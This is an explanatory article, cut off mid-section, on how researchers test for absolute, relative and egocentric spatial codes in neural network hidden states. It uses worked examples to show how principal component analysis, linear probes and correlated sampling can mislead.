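# Evidence for absolute and relative spatial coding in neural network hidden states, and its confounds

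## Hidden states, principal components and the two ways of coding position

Spatial coding in a neural network is the way its internal activity varies with an agent's position, the position of its goal, or the distance between them. Neuroscientists have long asked whether brain cells encode position in a frame fixed to the surroundings or one centred on the body, and machine-learning researchers now ask the same about artificial networks. They usually record a network's activity while it navigates or processes text about a place, project the recordings onto two axes and inspect the plot.

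In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) report a typical result. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on written records of random walks through small grids. The records used arbitrary two-letter names for the nodes and compass words for the moves, but contained no coordinates. When the researchers projected the model's activity for the different nodes onto two axes, the plot looked like the grid. They took this as a sign of a map-like, "allocentric" representation of space. How strongly the plot supports that conclusion depends on what it contains and what else could produce it.

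### What a hidden state is

A hidden state is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) of a network's internal activations at a given layer, for one step or one token. A token is a word or piece of a word. The vector has to contain different information in each of the two main kinds of network in this literature.

A recurrent network takes its inputs one at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state, at each step: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current input and hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state. That vector holds everything the network retains from past inputs. In the foraging agents that Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained by reinforcement learning in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, the vector has 512 numbers and is used by both the part of the network that selects actions and the part that estimates future reward. If such an agent returns to a food patch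 it can no longer see, those 512 numbers must contain some information about the patch's location. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Jeffrey Elman projected vectors like these in 1991 to follow a small recurrent network through the successive words of a sentence.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has one vector for every token at every layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives and leaves the earlier contents in place unless it happens to cancel them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the hidden state after two layers is

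h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the embedding (a learned vector for the token itself), each a is the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and each m is the output of a small feedforward network that works on one token at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 such layers and 768 numbers per vector. "The hidden state of a node at layer 8" therefore means the sum accumulated at that node's token by layer 8. A missing map at one token is weak evidence against spatial coding, since attention can still fetch the relevant information from an earlier token when a later layer needs it.

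The residual stream also has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. A single coordinate, such as the 14th number in the vector, therefore need not mean anything by itself. Researchers look for meaningful directions instead, most commonly using principal component analysis to choose them.

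### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the principal components. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes the standard procedure, which applies to hidden states as follows.

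1. Put n hidden states of p numbers each into the rows of a table, and subtract from every column its average. The cloud of points now has its centre at zero. Call the table X.
2. Form the covariance matrix S = XᵀX/(n − 1). It has p rows and p columns, and each entry records how strongly two of the p numbers vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the directions a for which Sa = λa. The variance of the data along a direction a of length one is aᵀSa, and maximising it leads to exactly this equation. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector.
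4. Project the centred states onto the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Two eigenvectors give two numbers per hidden state, enough for a flat plot.
5. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all. The result is the share of total variance that the component explains.

Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate principal component analysis with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and corresponds to overall size, and the second explains 16.7% and reflects shape. A two-dimensional plot of these components loses less than 5% of the variance, and they treat that percentage as the basic measure of how far to trust such a plot.

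The first two components can explain a high percentage of the variance without their plot showing a complete map. For example, an invented network on a 3×3 grid could have a hidden state of only three numbers: the column (−1, 0 or 1), the row (likewise) and the number of exits from the current node (two at corners, three at edges and four in the centre). Over the nine nodes, the column and the row each have variance 0.75 and the exits 0.5, and none of the three correlates with another. The first two components together explain 75% of the variance, and the plot is a perfect grid. Doubling the third number raises its variance to 2, so it becomes the first component and only one direction of the grid remains in the plot. The first two components now explain 79% of the variance, although the plot no longer shows the full grid. The network's information about position is the same in both versions.

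In the example, column and row have equal variance, so any rotated pair of directions in their plane could equally be the first two components, and the grid may appear tilted. Even when the eigenvalues differ, the sign of each component is arbitrary, so two programs may draw mirror images of the same data. Alignment between components and compass directions is informative only if something other than chance or a small difference in variance produced it.

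Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that principal component analysis can miss real structure and show structure that is absent from the process that generated the data.

### Single activations and class means

Many published maps plot class means, each of which is the average hidden state over all occurrences of one item, such as a grid node. Baumgartner and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each node within a walk before projecting. In a 50-step walk on nine nodes, each node appears five or six times on average.

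Averaging hidden states by node increases the share of variance that comes from differences between nodes. A single hidden state at a node reflects the token's name, its place in the sequence, the route so far and much else. If those influences vary independently from one occurrence to the next, averaging over m occurrences divides their variance by m and leaves the variance between nodes unchanged. For example, if differences between nodes make up 2% of the variance of single states, they make up about 9% in averages of five occurrences and about 95% in averages of a thousand. Two components could then explain nearly all the variance in a plot of the thousandfold averages, but a reader could easily mistake this variance among a few means for variance in the model's activity at large.

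In single activations, one direction can explain so much of the variance that a spatial pattern could sit far down the list of principal components, where nobody plots it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the components of 65,705 single activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 88 articles. In layers 3 to 6, the first component explains between 92% and 93% of the variance and the second less than 1%. In untrained copies of the model, the first component explains at most about 5% at those layers. Using either class means or single activations is acceptable, but a map in class means supports a weaker claim than a map in single activations, so a paper should say which it shows.

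### Absolute, relative and egocentric codes

Suppose an agent stands at (3,2), three squares east and two north of a fixed corner. It faces north, and its goal is at (5,2).

An absolute code, which neuroscientists call allocentric, represents position in a frame fixed to the environment, such as (3,2) in this example. A relative code represents displacement relative to a reference point that can move, such as a goal, another agent or the starting point. Here, the goal is two squares east. An egocentric code is a relative code whose axes turn with the agent's body or heading, so it represents the goal as two squares to the right. If only the goal moves, the agent's displacement from it changes but the agent's absolute position stays the same.

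| Situation | Absolute code of the agent | Goal relative to the agent | Egocentric code of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at (3,2) facing north, goal at (5,2) | (3,2) | 2 east | 2 to the right |
| Agent turns to face east | (3,2) | 2 east | 2 ahead |
| Agent and goal both shift one square north, agent facing north | (3,3) | 2 east | 2 to the right |
| Agent steps one square east, goal stays, agent facing north | (4,2) | 1 east | 1 to the right |

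Turning distinguishes egocentric codes from the other two, and moving the agent and goal together distinguishes absolute codes from relative ones. The change in the last row doesn't distinguish any of them, because all three codes change at once. Ordinary navigation towards a stationary goal consists mostly of such steps.

The reference frame of the inputs can shape what a model learns. *Space is a latent sequence* (2022) describes a model that infers a graph of hidden states from a stream of observations. On a 7×7 layout, the model used one state per location when observations and actions were defined by compass direction. When they depended on which way the agent faced, it used four states per location, one for each heading. The graph had the correct layout in both cases. Plotting the mean hidden state for each location would merge the four headings and make the two solutions look alike.

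A network's hidden states can contain both absolute and relative codes. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) reports decoders for an agent's own position, its goal's position and the egocentric direction to the goal, all trained on the same 256 units of one recurrent network. The direction decoder was off by about 60° on average, compared with 90° for random guessing, so the direction signal was weak but present.

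Papers use the word "allocentric" for different things. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use it for position relative to where the agent was at the first time step. By the definitions above, this is a relative code with the starting point as its reference. The starting point is fixed within an episode, so only a comparison across episodes with different starts can distinguish this code from an absolute one. If one episode starts at (1,1) and the next at (4,0), "two east and one north of the start" means (3,2) in the first and (6,1) in the second.

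### Probes, R² and ablation

Principal component analysis does not use location, and researchers add the colours and labels that mark it on the plots afterwards. A linear probe, also called a linear decoder, is a linear regression or classifier that researchers train to predict a variable, in this case location, from hidden states. For two grid coordinates it has the form ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the hidden state and W has one row of weights per coordinate.

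The usual score for a regression probe is R², the share of a variable's variance that the probe predicts. R² equals one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. Baumgartner and colleagues report about 0.93 at layer 8 for coordinates on a 4×4 grid, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.3 squares along each axis. The score needs to come from held-out data (examples not used to fit the probe), because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit even random labels.

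A low probe score is also ambiguous, because information may be present in a hidden state without being linearly decodable, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses. Egocentric codes are an example. If the displacement to the goal is (dₓ, d_y) and the heading is a unit vector (uₓ, u_y), the distance ahead is dₓuₓ + d_yu_y, a sum of products. Even if a network stored displacement and heading separately and perfectly, a linear probe for distance ahead would fail, because it cannot multiply one stored quantity by another.

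Ablation means removing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero. If navigation performance then drops sharply, the removed part mattered for navigation. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing this drop with the drop from removing random components of the same size, since almost any large removal will lower performance. They also caution that unchanged performance does not prove the removed information was unused, because the network may hold a second copy or compute the answer another way.

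### From a picture to a claim about the network

The argument from a plot to a spatial code has four steps:

1. The picture shows structure.
2. The structure matches space.
3. The network codes space in this particular frame.
4. The network uses that code.

Papers often move from the first step to the last within a paragraph, but each step needs different evidence. Showing that there is structure worth explaining requires a null model, meaning artificial or shuffled data that keep a suspected confound but lack the claimed code. If the null model produces the same picture, the picture is not evidence for the code. Showing that the structure matches space requires a measurement, such as a probe's R² on held-out walks, because people easily see grids in scatterplots that don't contain them.

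Identifying the frame of reference is harder because it requires comparison with alternative codes, which may not be spatial. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers and recurrent networks trained on constrained walks over a square lattice. In the transformers' last layer, the arrangement of activations closely resembled the correct next-step predictions. The possible next steps often depend on the walker's position, so a code for the next step can look like a code for position.

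*Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers train the probe after the network, on the network's finished representations, so the probe's success leaves open whether the network uses the decoded property in its own predictions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a ladder of causal questions, in which observing activations supports claims about association and only intervening on them supports claims about effects. Even a successful intervention is evidence only for the conditions tested, and more than one mechanism may be consistent with its result.

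The information a probe can decode from hidden states can differ from the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this difference in image-processing transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations for ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count.

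## How the correlation between positions can make one code look like the other

An agent's position is usually correlated with its goal's, because the agent starts some distance away and walks closer, and because walls limit where both can be. This correlation can make the main axis of an absolute code follow relative position. Even without correlation, a linear probe can partly recover absolute position from a network that stores only relative position. Simple algebra gives the size of both effects.

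### An absolute code with a relative main axis

Suppose an invented network follows an agent along a straight corridor. Let p be the agent's position and q the goal's, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. The network stores the two positions on perpendicular axes, so its hidden state is

h = p·a + q·b

where a and b are perpendicular directions of length one. This is an absolute code by construction, because no axis of the network holds p − q.

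In the plane of a and b, the covariance matrix S has 1 and r in its first row and r and 1 in its second. Multiplying it by the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives

S(1, 1) = (1 + r, r + 1) = (1 + r)(1, 1)

S(1, −1) = (1 − r, r − 1) = (1 − r)(1, −1)

The directions p + q and p − q are therefore eigenvectors, and the variances along them are 1 + r and 1 − r. At r = −0.6 these variances are 0.4 and 1.6, so the first principal component is the agent's position relative to the goal and explains 80% of the variance. A plot of this component would order the hidden states by displacement from the goal, even though the network does not code relative position.

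Task designers may require a minimum distance between the agent's start and the goal so that no episode is trivial. This ordinary choice can produce a correlation near −0.6 between the two positions. If the positions are drawn uniformly from all pairs at least 30% of the corridor's length apart, r is −0.58. With a minimum of half the corridor, r is −0.83 and the relative component explains 92% of the variance.

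Once the agent starts walking, the correlation changes sign. Suppose start and goal are independent and the agent walks straight to the goal at constant speed. After a fraction s of the trip, its position is (1 − s) times the start plus s times the goal. Averaged over the whole trip, its position has a variance of 2/3 and a covariance with the goal of 1/2, which gives r = 0.61. The first component of the same network now lies close to p + q, which is twice the midpoint between agent and goal, and explains 82% of the variance. The same network could therefore appear to use a relative code in recordings from the starts of episodes and an absolute code in recordings from whole episodes.

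The same thing happens on a flat surface. If r = −0.6 for both the east–west and north–south coordinates, and the two coordinates do not correlate with each other, the first two components are the two coordinates of displacement, possibly rotated. Their plot is a map centred on the goal. If the agent never comes near the goal in the recordings, the map has an empty centre and looks like a ring. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) treats rings in an agent's principal components as a preliminary sign that the agent codes direction and distance. Those rings may well have a cause other than this correlation, but a ring alone does not rule out an absolute code.

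### Small correlations and unequal gains

At r = 0 both variances equal 1, so the axes are arbitrary. At any other r, the components lie exactly along p + q and p − q. A correlation of −0.02 gives the same first axis as −0.6, but that axis explains 51% of the variance instead of 80%.

In real samples, chance differences in variance also rotate the axes when r is small. Climate scientists often apply Gerald North's rule of thumb to principal components of weather data: an eigenvalue λ estimated from n independent samples has an error of about λ√(2/n). With 200 samples, the error here is about 0.1. The gap between the two eigenvalues is 2|r|, so the axes are unreliable when |r| is below about 0.05. Successive steps of a walk resemble each other, so the effective number of samples is smaller than the number of steps.

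Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, show how often such components swap order. Two pressure patterns in the Southern Hemisphere differ by only about one percentage point in the variance they explain. Across simulations from 17 climate models, the two patterns swapped order between 0% and 93% of the time, depending on the model.

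The corridor example also assumes that the network stores both positions with equal gain, meaning that its activity changes equally strongly with each. If the gains are g and k, the hidden state is h = gp·a + kq·b, and the angle θ between the first component and the agent's axis satisfies

tan 2θ = 2rgk / (g² − k²)

When the two gains are equal and r is not zero, the first component lies at 45° to both axes. When the gains differ, it tilts towards the axis of the position with the larger gain, and at r = 0 it lies exactly on that axis. With r = −0.6 and the agent's position p at twice the gain of the goal's position q, the first component is proportional to p − 0.18q. It correlates at 0.99 with the agent's absolute position and at 0.94 with its position relative to the goal. A researcher who checked only one of these correlations could label the component absolute or relative, depending on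 which one they checked.

Unequal gains are probably common. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks trained to compute several features of their input represented some more strongly than others, depending on each feature's complexity, how common it was, where it appeared in the input and when the network learned it. Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, shows that such differences can strongly bias conclusions from principal component analysis and regression. A navigator could therefore represent its own position more strongly than the goal because its own position is easier to compute, even if its choices depended equally on both.

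Rescaling the data does not solve this. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the common practice of dividing each variable by its standard deviation when units of measurement differ. If one number in the hidden state encoded the agent's position and another encoded the goal's, this step would equalise the gains and move the first component back to exactly p − q. If the network spread both positions over many numbers, the effect would depend on how it spread them. Rescaling can therefore change whether the plot looks like absolute or relative coding.

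More data would not solve it either. In *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) find that single components generally do not match single underlying variables, even when the distributions are known exactly. In one of their examples, a jet of wind varies independently in strength and position. When the position changes are relatively large, the time course of the first component is proportional to the product of strength and displacement.

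Position can also be largely missing from the leading principal components. In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to track one or two moving agents from their speeds and directions. In the single-agent networks, the leading components did not predict the agent's location well. Partial least squares, which selects directions by their covariance with location, found ten dimensions that did.

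### What a successful probe leaves open

A linear probe does not rank directions by variance, but it can still decode relative position from an absolute code of both positions. In the corridor network, the agent's position p is aᵀh and the goal's position q is bᵀh, so a probe with weights aᵀ − bᵀ outputs p − q exactly, with R² = 1 at every correlation below 1. Successfully decoding relative position therefore does not show that the network has a relative code.

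Now suppose a second network stores only d = p − q. To see how well a probe can predict the agent's absolute position from it, take three steps:

1. The covariance of p with d is var(p) − cov(p, q) = 1 − r.
2. The variance of d is 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r).
3. For a single predictor, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances, so R² = (1 − r)² / [2(1 − r)] = (1 − r)/2.

A purely relative code can predict half of the variance in absolute position when the positions are independent, and 80% when the correlation between them is r = −0.6.

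| Correlation r | First component when the network stores p and q | R² for p − q when it stores p and q | R² for p when it stores only p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | p − q, 80% of variance | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | arbitrary, 50% of variance | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | p + q, 80% of variance | 1 | 0.2 |

The formula also holds in the other direction, because R² between two single variables is symmetric. If a network stores the agent's position but not the goal's, a probe can still predict displacement from the goal with R² = (1 − r)/2.

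A representation that contains only the displacement between two objects, and neither position, can still get fairly high scores for both positions on a measure in current use. *S-RL Toolbox* (2018), a set of tools for evaluating learned representations in robotics, scores each true coordinate by its highest absolute correlation with any learned dimension. In its task with a random target, the true coordinates are the two of the robot and the two of the target. If the two positions have equal variance and correlation r, and the learned dimensions hold only the displacement, each of the four coordinates would score √((1 − r)/2), which is 0.71 when the positions are independent.

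A purely relative code predicts the agent's absolute position better when the goal moves less than the agent. If the two positions are independent and the goal's variance is v times the agent's, the code predicts the agent's position with R² = 1/(1 + v). This gives 0.9 when the goal's standard deviation is a third of the agent's. A probe score for absolute position is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how much the goal moved and how its position correlated with the agent's. A score well above the value expected from displacement alone is evidence that the network encodes more than displacement.

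Even then, a linear probe cannot distinguish a network that stores p and q from one that stores p and p − q, because each pair is a linear transformation of the other. The codes differ in which combination of p and q has the larger gain, and possibly in which one later parts of the network use.

### Goals and starting points that never move

If the goal position q is always the same place c, the relative position p − q equals p − c. It differs from the absolute position p only by a constant, so no analysis of the recordings can separate the two codes. A probe trained on one predicts the other with the same R² after a change in its bias term. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, which removes the constant. A non-linear decoder does not help, because both descriptions assign each hidden state to the same location.

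Subtracting each episode's average from all positions, a common normalisation, can create this problem in data that did not have it. In many tasks the goal stays fixed within an episode and moves only between episodes, so the subtraction removes the goal's position q and makes p and p − q identical.

Fixed starting points have the same effect on displacement from the start. Splitting each episode into training and test parts does not remove this effect, because both parts have the same starting point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, for example, fitted their decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%.

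### Why egocentric coordinates are not linear

Egocentric codes cause the opposite problem, where a probe can fail even though the network has all the information. For a displacement (dₓ, d_y) to the goal and a heading (uₓ, u_y), the distance ahead is dₓuₓ + d_yu_y and the distance to the right is dₓu_y − d_yuₓ. No linear function can replace these products. Four cases are enough to show this, with the goal two squares east or west of the agent and the agent facing east or west.

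| | Agent faces east | Agent faces west |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 2 squares east | 2 ahead | −2 ahead |
| Goal 2 squares west | −2 ahead | 2 ahead |

A linear function of positions and heading adds one contribution from the goal's side and another from the heading, so its values on the two diagonals of the table must have equal sums. The actual sums are 4 and −4. If all four cases are equally common, the best linear prediction is zero everywhere and R² is 0, even if the network stores both positions and the heading perfectly.

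Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, is a real case with the same structure. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20% at every layer, little better than probes on an untrained network. It concluded that any internal board state did not have "a simple linear form". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, linear probes exceeded 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

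Let a disc's absolute colour be c = 1 for black and −1 for white, and let s = 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The relative label is m = cs, so the absolute colour is also a product, c = ms. A change of player flips m but leaves c fixed, much as an agent turning around changes relative directions but not absolute ones. If colours and turns are balanced and independent, c is uncorrelated with both m and s, so they do not help a linear probe predict c.

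*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains how the earlier probes still classified many squares correctly. The paper gave a linear probe a record of which player had placed a disc on each square, ignoring later flips. Adding Othello-GPT's hidden state to this record changed accuracy by −0.001 for the absolute colours, but raised it by 0.180 for the relative labels. Simple features of the input thus already contained what linear probes could read about absolute colour.

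Researchers can look for a hidden product by fitting a separate linear probe for each heading. At a fixed heading, uₓ and u_y are constants, so the egocentric coordinates are linear in displacement. If these probes succeed where a single probe for all headings fails, the network encodes the displacement but has probably not rotated it into the body's frame. A non-linear decoder, such as the one with 256 hidden units in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018), can do the rotation itself, so its success shows that the information is present but not which frame the network stores it in.

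Head-centred and room-centred codes can be told apart only if the heading varies. In *Egocentric and allocentric representations in auditory cortex*, a study of neurons in moving animals, 92 units responded to a sound's location while the animal stood at the centre of a ring of speakers and faced forward. The frames of the head and the room coincide in that position, so those recordings alone could not show whether a unit coded location relative to the head or the room. The frames differed in other recordings, made as the animals moved freely.

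### Sampling that separates the codes

Researchers can remove the correlation that comes from approaching a goal by recording every combination of agent and goal position equally often. If the agent is simulated, they can move it to a random square, let it take in its new surroundings for a few steps and then record. They can also give less weight to common combinations in existing recordings, but this can't make up for combinations that never occurred. Random starts alone are not enough, because the correlation of 0.61 for an agent walking straight to its goal was calculated with random starts.

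Walls can make an absolute code look relative even when the two positions are independent. In the 2.2-metre arena that Redman and colleagues used, two agents can be 2 metres apart along one axis only if they are within 20 centimetres of opposite walls. A unit that responds to walls will therefore appear to respond to large separations. Redman and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained to output activity tied to the agents' absolute positions. Its border units, which were most active near walls in ordinary maps, responded most at extreme separations when the researchers plotted their activity against relative position.

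The network also had units that responded most when the agents were close together. Removing the units with the most information about relative position increased tracking errors significantly more than removing random units. Redman and colleagues conclude that the network uses an efficient code for relative position. The removal is good evidence that those units matter for tracking, but weaker evidence that they code relative rather than absolute position. The training target summed the activity caused by each agent at each place, so a unit that has a threshold and responds to one fixed place could also be most active when both agents are there. The researchers caution that small separations dominated their samples and can distort the information score.

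Removing the effect of walls requires every displacement to occur at every agent position. In a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 9, for instance, researchers could keep the agent in cells 4 to 6 and place the goal at every displacement from three cells left to three cells right. All 21 combinations fit inside the corridor. The agent's position and the displacement are then independent, so a purely relative code predicts the agent's position with R² = 0.

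However, this design gives the agent's and goal's positions a correlation of 0.38, and no design can avoid this kind of trade-off. The covariance of the agent's position p with the displacement p − q is var(p) − cov(p, q), so if the agent moves at all, its position must be correlated with the goal's position q, the displacement, or both. Independent agent and goal positions are better for principal component analysis, because they remove the correlation that tilts the axes, while independent position and displacement are better for comparing probes.

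Starting points should be randomized rather than fixed, and comparisons should match the number of steps taken. Without step matching, a network that only counts steps may seem to code distance from the start, because agents tend to be farther away later in an episode. This matters for results like those in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022), where position relative to the start was one of the two quantities most predictable from a navigator's hidden state.

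Animal experiments need the same variation but have less control over it. *Spatiotemporal Coding in the Macaque Supplementary Eye Fields* compared 11 egocentric models of neural responses, then tested the best one against models centred on a landmark. The variation needed to distinguish the models came partly from where the experimenters placed the stimuli and partly from the monkeys' gaze errors and combinations of eye and head position, which differed between trials.

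When researchers cannot change the sampling, they can fit several variables jointly and check whether each one improves the prediction. *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries* did this for neurons that respond to corners, using position, head direction, running speed and the egocentric bearing to the nearest corner. For most of the neurons, no variable improved on position alone. A joint linear fit cannot decide between p, q and p − q, because any two of them determine the third. Experimenters can instead move the reference point. In *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, changing a landmark shifted egocentric codes but not allocentric ones.

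## Why smoothly varying data produce maps and waves under principal component analysis

Hidden states from a grid can look like a map under principal component analysis even if the network has no axis for east–west or north–south. They only need to be similar at nearby positions. The leading components are then waves that vary slowly across the space, and two such waves at right angles look much like a pair of coordinates.

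### Why the components are waves

Each row of the matrix X holds the average hidden state at one of n positions, after the data are centred. Principal component analysis works with XᵀX, which compares the dimensions of the hidden state. The matrix XXᵀ compares positions. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the centred states at positions i and j, which measures their similarity.

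The matrices XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If u is a unit eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue λ, then XᵀX(Xᵀu) = Xᵀ(XXᵀu) = λXᵀu, so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX. Projecting the hidden states onto that direction gives √λ·u. The entries of u are therefore the plot coordinates up to a scale factor, and the plot depends on the hidden states only through the similarities between positions.

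Suppose similarity depends only on distance, and the positions are evenly spaced along a corridor. Then the entries on each diagonal of the similarity matrix are equal, because they compare positions the same distance apart. This is called a Toeplitz matrix, and the eigenvectors of a large Toeplitz matrix are close to sine and cosine waves.

The reason is easiest to see on a ring, where there are no ends. Let c(d) be the similarity of two positions d steps apart, and let cos(ωj) be a wave that fits a whole number of times around the ring. Multiplying the wave by the similarity matrix gives, at position i,

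Σ c(d) cos(ω(i + d)) = cos(ωi) Σ c(d) cos(ωd) − sin(ωi) Σ c(d) sin(ωd)

The last sum is zero, because the terms for d steps one way and d steps the other way cancel. The result is the original wave multiplied by Σ c(d) cos(ωd), so the wave is an eigenvector and this factor is its eigenvalue. A slow wave has almost the same value at nearby positions, where c(d) is large, so its eigenvalue is large. A fast wave changes sign between neighbours, so most of the sum cancels and its eigenvalue is small.

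For example, take a ring of eight positions where similarity halves with each step between positions. After centring, the two slowest waves (a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle around the ring) together explain 57% of the variance. Plotting one against the other places the eight positions on a perfect circle. The fastest wave, which changes sign from each position to the next, explains only 6%.

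*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) shows the same result for particles and magnetic spins on a lattice, provided the system is statistically the same everywhere and has no edges. With enough samples, the components are waves, and each eigenvalue approaches the average squared amplitude of its wave in the data. The symmetry alone determines the shapes of the components, so only the eigenvalues depend on the particular system.

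### A map from random hidden states

On a square grid, the similarity matrix consists of Toeplitz blocks, and its eigenvectors are close to two-dimensional cosine waves. The first two eigenvectors are usually gradients at right angles to each other, and the next two are usually shaped like a saddle and a mound. JPEG compression uses the same cosine waves because they closely approximate the principal components of images.

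A hypothetical network on a 3×3 grid shows how good a map PCA can produce from smoothly varying data. The hidden states for two nodes have similarity ρ if the nodes are one step apart, ρ² if they are two steps apart, and so on. The states are otherwise random vectors, with so many dimensions that chance similarities are negligible. The construction does not refer to rows or columns.

| Similarity of neighbours (ρ) | Variance explained by the first two components | R² for row and column from those two components |
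|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 on average |
| 0.2 | 34% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 65% | above 0.99 |

The R² values come from a linear fit to all nine nodes, with none held out. At ρ = 0 the hidden states of different nodes are unrelated, so the components are arbitrary and there is no map. At ρ = 0.2, a weak similarity, the plot is already a recognisable grid. At ρ = 0.5 the only visible flaw in the grid is that the corners are slightly too close to the centre. At this value the third component is shaped like a bowl and explains 14% of the variance, and the fourth is shaped like a saddle and explains 13%.

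### Arcs along a corridor

On a line, the waves are half-cosines. If t is the fraction of the way along a corridor, the first component is close to cos(πt), which falls steadily from one end to the other. The second is close to cos(2πt), which is high at both ends and low in the middle. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second component is a quadratic function of the first, and plotting one against the other gives an arc, often called a horseshoe.

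The second component is easy to mistake for a separate spatial variable. If a goal is in the middle of the corridor, cos(2πt) correlates at 0.99 with the agent's distance from it. A researcher could report that one component encodes absolute position and another encodes distance to the goal, even though the similarities between the network's hidden states depend only on position and would be the same without a goal.

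Greenish warblers are a real example. These birds live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau but do not interbreed where its two ends meet, so in genetic terms their habitat is a line. In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens reanalysed published data on 62 genetic markers in these birds. The first component followed position along the ring and the second followed distance from its midpoint, so together they formed a horseshoe. The third had no clear relation to geography, as in their simulations of small datasets, where noise hid the faster waves.

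The number of statistically significant components can exceed the number of spatial variables. Novembre and Stephens simulated 50 individuals from a line of 100 populations and applied a standard significance test to the eigenvalues. Twelve components were significant, although the habitat had only one dimension.

### Waves that geneticists read as migrations

Much of this mathematics became well known through a dispute about human prehistory. Starting in the 1970s, the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues applied principal component analysis to gene frequencies from many populations and drew each component as a map. They interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of ancient migrations. In Europe, the first component changed gradually from southeast to northwest, and they attributed this gradient to farmers who spread from the Near East about 10,000 years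 ago.

In 2008 Novembre and Stephens showed that the same shapes appear without any such event. They simulated populations on a 31×31 lattice, with neighbours exchanging migrants at the same constant rate everywhere, and sampled 225 of the populations. In all ten runs the first component was a gradient and the second was a perpendicular gradient. The third was typically a saddle and the fourth a mound or bowl.

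The angle of the first gradient varied between runs, but four of the ten shared a northwest–southeast gradient even though their migration histories were independent. Similar axes in a few separately trained networks would likewise be weak evidence that the networks had learned the same thing.

A gradient can also mislead about the direction of a large migration that did take place. In 2010 François, Currat and colleagues, in *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture*, simulated farmers spreading across Europe from the southeast. In 19 of the 20 simulations in which the farmers completely replaced the earlier inhabitants, the first gradient ran perpendicular to the expansion. They suggest that chance changes in gene frequencies at the advancing front made different parts of the front genetically distinct, so the largest differences lay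 across the direction of travel.

One remedy is to model the local similarity explicitly. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, combined principal component analysis with a statistical model of spatial covariance, so that the components describe the genetic structure left after correcting for that covariance. This correction might remove too much from hidden states, because a genuine code for position may itself vary smoothly and could be subtracted along with the confound.

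### Random walks and curves in time

Successive hidden states from one episode resemble each other, just as those from neighbouring positions do, so time can produce waves too. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes an early example from a 2016 conference paper, which plotted snapshots of a network's weights during training. The plots contained strange oscillations and Lissajous curves, which a point traces when its two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies.

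Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk produces such curves. In their model, each point xₜ equals the previous point plus a random step ξₜ with mean zero: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ. A simplified version of their argument follows.

1. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, independent steps are almost perpendicular to one another. Scale them so that the average squared length is 1.
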